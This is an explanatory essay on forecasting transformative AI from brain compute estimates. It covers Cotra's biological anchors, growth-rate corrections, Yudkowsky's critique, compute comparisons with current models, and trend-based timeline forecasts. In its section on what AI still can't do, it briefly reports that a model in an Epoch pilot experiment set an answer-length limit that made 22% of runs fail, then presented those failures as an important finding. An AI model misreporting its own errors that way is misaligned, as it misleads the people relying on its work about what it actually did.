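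Alexander reports that Davidson's model originally moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and that Crox's rerun with corrected growth rates moved it to 2030. Crox also reduced the compute requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, based on his estimate that AI systems from 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so growth rates alone don't explain the difference.

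Crox started from a version of the model that gave 2040. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and lowering the compute requirement brought it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios he later built, which range from 2026 to 2035. The compute requirement therefore still mattered in the rerun, but Crox lowered it because of what AI systems could do, not because of new evidence about brains.

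The 2030 result also doesn't show that Cotra's brain figure was right. Alexander judged that result against what other forecasters expected in early 2026, and those forecasters could be wrong. An opposite error elsewhere, such as in the horizon length, could have offset an error in the brain figure.

### A brain error and a growth error compared

We compare the two errors by applying both to the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander notes that using this anchor alone barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. We assume effective compute starts at 1e23 FLOP in 2020, about the amount used to train GPT-3, and then grows at a constant rate. The resulting dates illustrate how the model responds and are not forecasts.

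| Brain FLOP/s | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10 times higher | 2044 | 2033 |
| 1,000 times higher | 2050 | 2036 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by nearly ten years. At the slower growth rate, with the exponent of 1.8, the brain estimate would have to be about 1,000 times too low to delay the date by as much. A tenfold error moves the date by only two or three years. Even with a brain figure 1,000 times higher, the faster growth rate gives an earlier date than Cotra's original figure does with the slower rate.

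An error in the brain figure changes the compute requirement by a fixed amount, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6, it will be three times larger than expected after one year, about 700 times larger after six, and 1,000 times larger soon after.

Some forecasts don't use the brain figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, so a new discovery about dendrites or astrocytes would not directly change its date for that milestone.

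## How should forecasters use brain estimates now?

Cotra's 2020 forecast predicted too late a date, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected, so its record is a poor test of whether it should have used the brain's FLOP/s. Some critics think the figure has no bearing on AI. Others treat it as an upper limit on what a machine should need, and a few take the complexity of dendrites as a sign that human-level AI is further off. Forecasters had little evidence for choosing between these views in 2020, but AI systems now match people at enough tasks to provide some.

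### Is the brain's computation relevant to AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected brain-based forecasting in a 2021 essay. Scott Alexander quotes much of it in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the debate.

Yudkowsky starts with Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at about 1e13 FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached Moravec's projected speed in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec forgot about training. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks Moravec made a deeper mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. We know much less about how either would use computation to think, and he sees no reason to expect them to need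 similar amounts.

If he is right, discoveries about dendrites and astrocytes shouldn't move a forecast in either direction.

Alexander adds a parody in which a Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space, and notices that the moon already does. The longest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres, the scientist thinks the moon is 350,000 metres across, and ships double in length every 18 years. Reaching the moon's size takes 10.8 doublings, so the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Extrapolating a growth curve to a natural yardstick will always produce a date, even when the yardstick is irrelevant.

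Yudkowsky also objects to assuming that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a task needs. Cotra assumed that this requirement halves every two to three years. If so, Yudkowsky argues, programmers limited to the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that reached that level about a decade later, and he thinks they plainly could not have.

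Mark Xu, replying to the essay, suggested that extra compute improves each algorithm only over a certain range, and that new algorithms help largely by extending that range. In Christiano's chess example, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, so the gain from algorithms looks modest beside the gain from hardware. But the same gain looks enormous at the 2015 standard of play, which the 1995 program could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute.

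A brain estimate can be a useful target only if developers have a method whose results keep improving as compute increases to that amount. Carlsmith attaches a similar condition to his estimate.

### A defence, and how far it goes

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander partly defends Cotra's approach. He points out that AI has kept improving fairly smoothly with compute, without the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. He counts two breaks in the trends. Training runs started growing faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and the length of tasks that AI can complete started growing faster around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. He thinks the 2024 change was too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

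Alexander is more critical of the anchors. AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, so a horizon of seconds was too short. Few projects really take years, so a horizon of a year was probably too long. If the right figure is between a few weeks and a few months, as the AI Futures Project has guessed, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least a factor of ten. The errors roughly cancelled in the average, and Alexander says he can't tell whether that was because the method was good or because she was lucky.

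Luck is hard to rule out. When a rough estimate multiplies several guesses, small errors tend to cancel, but only if every guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give a total error of about 2^√5, or 4.7. If one is wrong by a factor of a million, the other four can't make up for it. Similarly, averaging several anchors helps only if some of them are relevant, and it is doubtful that the nervous systems of worms are.

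The change in 2024 can also be read as at least close to the kind of surprise Yudkowsky warned about, because letting a model compute for longer improves its answers without a larger training run.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than the forecast implied, and Alexander credits him for this. Still, someone who ignored compute altogether would have missed the main cause of progress since 2020. The record supports tracking compute but doesn't show whether the brain is any guide to how much is enough.

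### The brain as an upper limit

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested a more modest use of brain estimates, as an upper limit on the compute machines need to match the brain. Machines will match it with the same amount of compute if the brain uses the best possible algorithm, and with less if it uses a worse one.

This avoids most of Yudkowsky's objection, because it doesn't assume that machines and brains work alike. It depends on researchers finding good algorithms soon after they have the compute to run them. Kosoy was summarising a view that they always do, and she doubted part of it.

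Multiplying the brain estimate by 10 or even 100 makes little difference to whether hardware exists that could run a finished system, though it makes a large difference to how many copies a company could afford to run. Fugaku, the 2020 supercomputer, could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s, nearly 300 times the 1.4e15 used here as a starting point for the brain. Dendrites and glia would have to raise the estimate by more than that factor before it exceeded what that one machine could supply.

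The upper limit is also likely to be too high, because a neuron's complexity is as easy to mistake for useful computation as a transistor's. Raising the limit pushes back a forecast date only if the forecaster thinks AI will need an amount of compute close to the limit.

### Complex neurons as a reason for later dates

Dettmers, who estimated the brain's compute at 1e21 FLOP/s, and St Jules both took the complexity of neurons as a sign that artificial networks are further behind brains than they seem.

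Forecasters who argue that complex neurons imply a later date for AI have to show that the extra processing helps with the tasks in question, that no method using less compute would do as well, and that developers don't already have the compute. The imitation and training experiments give some evidence that the processing is useful, but almost none that machines need to copy it, since small conventional networks solved most of the same tasks.

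A better argument is that people learn from far less experience than AI systems do, and dendrites may help explain how. Even if they do, this could move a forecast earlier or later. Suppose that copying the brain's learning rules made a system use 100 times as much compute per example but let it learn from a thousandth of the examples. Training would then take a tenth of the compute, so the forecast would move earlier. It would move later if there were evidence that efficient learning needs dendritic detail and that today's methods can't make up for lacking it by using more data.

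### How much compute do present systems use?

AI companies publish little about compute, but enough is known for a rough comparison. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including training after the initial phase. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released that year, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

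If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, training a leading AI model with 1e26 FLOP takes as much computation as a brain performs in about 3,200 years, or 100 of the 32-year lifetimes in Cotra's lifetime anchor. If the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, the same training run equals only 28 hours of brain activity, and a run 100 times as large equals less than four months.

The compute needed to run a model is harder to pin down. According to an unconfirmed leak reported in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has about 10 trillion parameters. A transformer needs roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If every parameter were active, Astra would use 2e13 FLOP per token, or 1e15 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and if Astra activated a tenth of them, it would use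 1e14 FLOP/s. These figures are illustrations based on a rumour, but even if they were 100 times too low, one running copy would use far less than 1e21 FLOP/s.

Models can also make up for a low rate by working longer, so comparing the total computation spent on a task is fairer. The table compares a person thinking about a problem for an hour with a model producing a million tokens on the same problem, assuming all 10 trillion of its parameters are active.

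| | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's total for one hour | 3.6e18 FLOP | 3.6e24 FLOP |
| Model's total for a million tokens | 2e19 FLOP | 2e19 FLOP |
| Person's total ÷ model's total | 0.18 | 180,000 |

The model uses about five times as much computation as the person on the lower figure, but the person uses 180,000 times as much as the model on the higher one. If only 1% of the brain's activity contributed to solving the problem, the person would still use 1,800 times as much on the higher figure.

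Whether this matters depends on what the models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to solve it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

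These results are strong evidence that solving such problems does not require 1e21 FLOP/s. A forecaster who assumed it did would have expected the results decades later. The results don't show how much computation neurons perform, since Astra may solve the problems completely differently from the way neurons do.

AI models learn from human writing, which records the results of an enormous amount of human thought, so their training compute leaves out much of the work that produced their knowledge. Comparing that compute with brain estimates shows how much compute it takes to reach human performance after learning from people. Reaching it from scratch could take far more. This hardly matters for most forecasts, because developers have the writing.

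### What AI systems still can't do

The evidence covers only tasks on which AI has already matched human performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's employees do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on the real tasks.

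*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same project, gives a better idea of how models fail. It found that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it.

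Models also have trouble inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, although the models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

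A shortage of brain-like computation is one possible explanation for these gaps, but the results don't favour it over others. A model that mistakes its own error for a discovery may lack good judgement because of how its developers trained it. It may also need a larger network, or more time to check its work. Researchers could test the compute explanation by giving the same model ten or 100 times as much compute per task and seeing whether the gap closes. Until then, a forecaster can reasonably allow for a moderately higher compute requirement on these tasks than on the ones AI has matched. It would be odd to conclude from these gaps that the requirement is a million times higher, because work as varied as mathematics and exploring new environments turned out to need so much less.

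### What current forecasts use instead

Forecasters now mostly extrapolate from AI systems. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Their main new evidence came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the factor that Lifland and his coauthors attribute to AI. They then used several methods to estimate the date:

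| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
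| Use a simple model by Davidson of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they became unhappy with using the length of coding tasks to set the AI Futures Model's compute requirement because nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation of coding. They now prefer to measure how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the growth of the result. If AI doubled an engineer's speed, the result would be 1, and three doublings of that result would take it to 8, a ninefold speed-up. They also have a version based on AI companies' revenue, and none of these methods starts from the brain.

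Such forecasts can respond to new evidence within months. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the authors' earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

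They can also be badly wrong in ways that a brain estimate would not be. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR's own estimate is loose, since METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the methods in the table rely on the same few months of progress, much of it at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

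Brain estimates are most likely to remain useful for abilities that show no trend to extrapolate. If AI showed no sign of learning some skill that people have, a forecaster might still ask whether the brain's resources suggest an upper limit on the compute needed. For abilities that are improving every few months, the trend is much better evidence than a brain estimate.

### Building a brain estimate without counting twice

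A forecaster who uses brain estimates should first decide whether to estimate the compute needed to simulate the brain, the compute sufficient to match its abilities, or the compute needed to train an AI system. To forecast training compute, the forecaster should look for findings that change what a machine needs to perform or learn.

Next, forecasters should check what the starting figure already includes. The top of Carlsmith's range, 1e17 FLOP/s, already allows for about 100 constantly updated subunits in every neuron. A multiplier of 80 for those subunits makes sense if we start from 1.4e15, a figure for neurons without dendrites. Applying it to 1e17 would give 8e18 and count the dendrites twice.

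Dendrites and glia need care too, because an error about one may come with an error about the other. Both would probably follow if simple models turned out to miss a lot of local processing around synapses, or if learning needed much more detail than modellers assume. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dendrites raise the estimate tenfold and a 20% chance that glia do, and that the two multiply:

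| | No increase | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| The errors always occur together | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The average shift is 0.4 orders of magnitude whether or not the errors occur together, but a hundredfold increase is five times as likely if they do.

Multiplying the increases in compute from dendrites and astrocytes is often wrong. If a model can handle the two separately, the extra compute for each is added to the original. If each alone would raise compute tenfold, the total is 1 + 9 + 9, or 19 times the original. The increases would multiply only if the model had to repeat the astrocyte calculation for every step in the dendrites.

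### A worked mixture

It helps to write the uncertainty as a set of weighted multipliers. The example below uses invented weights and starts from 1e15 FLOP/s for the compute a machine would need to match the brain. A multiplier of 1 means a simple model is enough, and 10 allows for a few subunits per neuron and some detailed processing by astrocytes. A multiplier of 300 roughly corresponds to giving each neuron the smallest ELM model, and 1e6 to giving each one the seven-layer convolutional network.

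| Multiplier | Weight | Orders of magnitude | Weight × orders of magnitude | Weight × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 12% | 2.48 | 0.30 | 36 |
| 1e6 | 3% | 6 | 0.18 | 30,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.73 | About 30,000 |

The median multiplier is 1, because more than half of the weight is on that value. The average shift is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5.3, but the arithmetic mean of the multipliers is about 30,000.

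The mean is so high because the multiplier of 1e6 contributes 99.9% of it, with only 3% of the weight. A forecaster who used the mean to correct the brain estimate would get 3e19 FLOP/s, which they think is 97% likely to be too high. The mean would be appropriate for someone who had to pay for however much compute proved necessary, since the bill rises in proportion to the compute. Dates depend on orders of magnitude, because developers' effective compute multiplies every year. With the recent growth rate and the exponent of 1.8 from Cotra's neural-network anchors, the average delay across the mixture is 1.3 years, while putting the mean into the same formula gives nearly eight.

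An average also hides the unlikely case, so forecasters should report it separately. This forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance of a delay of about ten years.

The results respond very differently to changes in the weights:

| Weights on 1, 10, 300 and 1e6 | Median | Average shift (orders of magnitude) | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 12%, 3% | 1 | 0.73 | 30,000 |
| 63%, 25%, 12%, 0% | 1 | 0.55 | 39 |
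| 80%, 15%, 4.9%, 0.1% | 1 | 0.28 | 1,000 |
| 45%, 30%, 20%, 5% | 10 | 1.10 | 50,000 |

Removing the 3% weight on 1e6 reduces the mean from 30,000 to 39 but lowers the average shift by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude. Nobody can confidently say whether the right weight is 3%, 0.1% or zero, so a mean that depends almost entirely on it is of little use. The median is too insensitive, staying at 1 in three of the four rows regardless of how the rest of the weight is spread.

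### Updating on what AI can do

The weights should change as AI systems improve. For each multiplier, the forecaster asks how likely present AI performance would be, given the compute that present systems use, if that multiplier were correct. Multiplying each weight by that likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the new weights. The likelihoods here are again invented:

| Multiplier | Old weight | Likelihood of present AI performance | New weight |
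|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 30% | 19.4% |
| 300 | 12% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 1e6 | 3% | 1% | 0.08% |

The likelihood for 1e6 is low but not zero, because the tasks AI has matched could be unusually easy for machines and the remaining ones could need far more compute. The average shift falls from 0.73 to 0.28 orders of magnitude.

Forecasters can use the same calculation for new neuroscience findings. Suppose an experimental result is twice as likely if the multiplier is at least 10 as it is if the multiplier is 1. The weight on a multiplier of 1 falls from 77.5% to about 63%, and the average shift rises from 0.28 to 0.45 orders of magnitude. At the recent growth rate, and with the exponent of 1.8, that would move the forecast by about four months.
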